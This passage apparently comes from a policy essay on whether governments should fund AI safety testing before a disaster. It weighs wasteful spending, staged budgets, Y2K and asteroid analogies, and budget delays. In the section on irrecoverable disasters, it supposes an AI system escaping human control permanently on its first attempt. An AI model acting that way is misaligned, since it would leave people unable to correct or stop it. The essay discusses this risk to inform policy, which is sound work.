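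The argument works well for a small testing office but less well for "almost unlimited" spending, because a large enough possible benefit can justify nearly any program, including a useless one. Somebody still has to show that the chance of success is closer to 5% than to zero, and that the same money would not do more good elsewhere. The argument also relies on the assumption that failure costs only money. Critics thought the laboratories built after the anthrax letters had increased the danger. AI safety spending could also do harm, for example if a government agency let models with dangerous abilities leak or get stolen.

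Governments can limit the waste by first funding things that would be useful in many situations. Skilled staff can move from one kind of test to another as AI changes, but an expensive tool built for one kind of model may soon be worthless. Increasing budgets in steps also makes sense. Annual spending on the Year 2000 effort grew from $72 million to $2.7 billion in two years as agencies learned how much work they had.

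### If the first disaster is irrecoverable

Waiting for a disaster makes sense only if people can recover from the first one. Small asteroids hit Earth far more often than large ones, so an explosion like the one over Chelyabinsk is likely to come long before an impact that could end civilization. Similarly, most disease outbreaks never become pandemics. With AI, there may not be smaller disasters first to serve as warnings. A system capable enough to escape human control permanently might do so the first time it tried, and a company that has released a dangerous model for anyone to download can't take it back.

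The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against the worst version of this fear, because AI models caused small, public failures before causing a large one. But the next failure may not be small, and lessons from today's models may not apply to much more capable ones. Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in the comments on Soares's essay. He thought any AI system that gave a warning early enough to be useful would be very different from the systems that could destroy humanity, so governments would have to make a large leap in reasoning from one to the other.

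The possibility of extinction doesn't settle what governments should do. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian countries would probably continue the research if democracies restricted it. These are reasons to be cautious about banning AI development, but much weaker reasons to delay funding people who can test it, since testing doesn't require anyone to stop development.

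Delay also does more harm when the danger changes quickly. The regular budget process can take nineteen months to respond to a disaster. Egan and colleagues note that the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete nearly tripled in 180 days of 2025, while officials were writing the White House's AI Action Plan. At that pace, the length would grow roughly thirtyfold in nineteen months. Congress could provide emergency money sooner, but the agency would still have to find and hire the experts.
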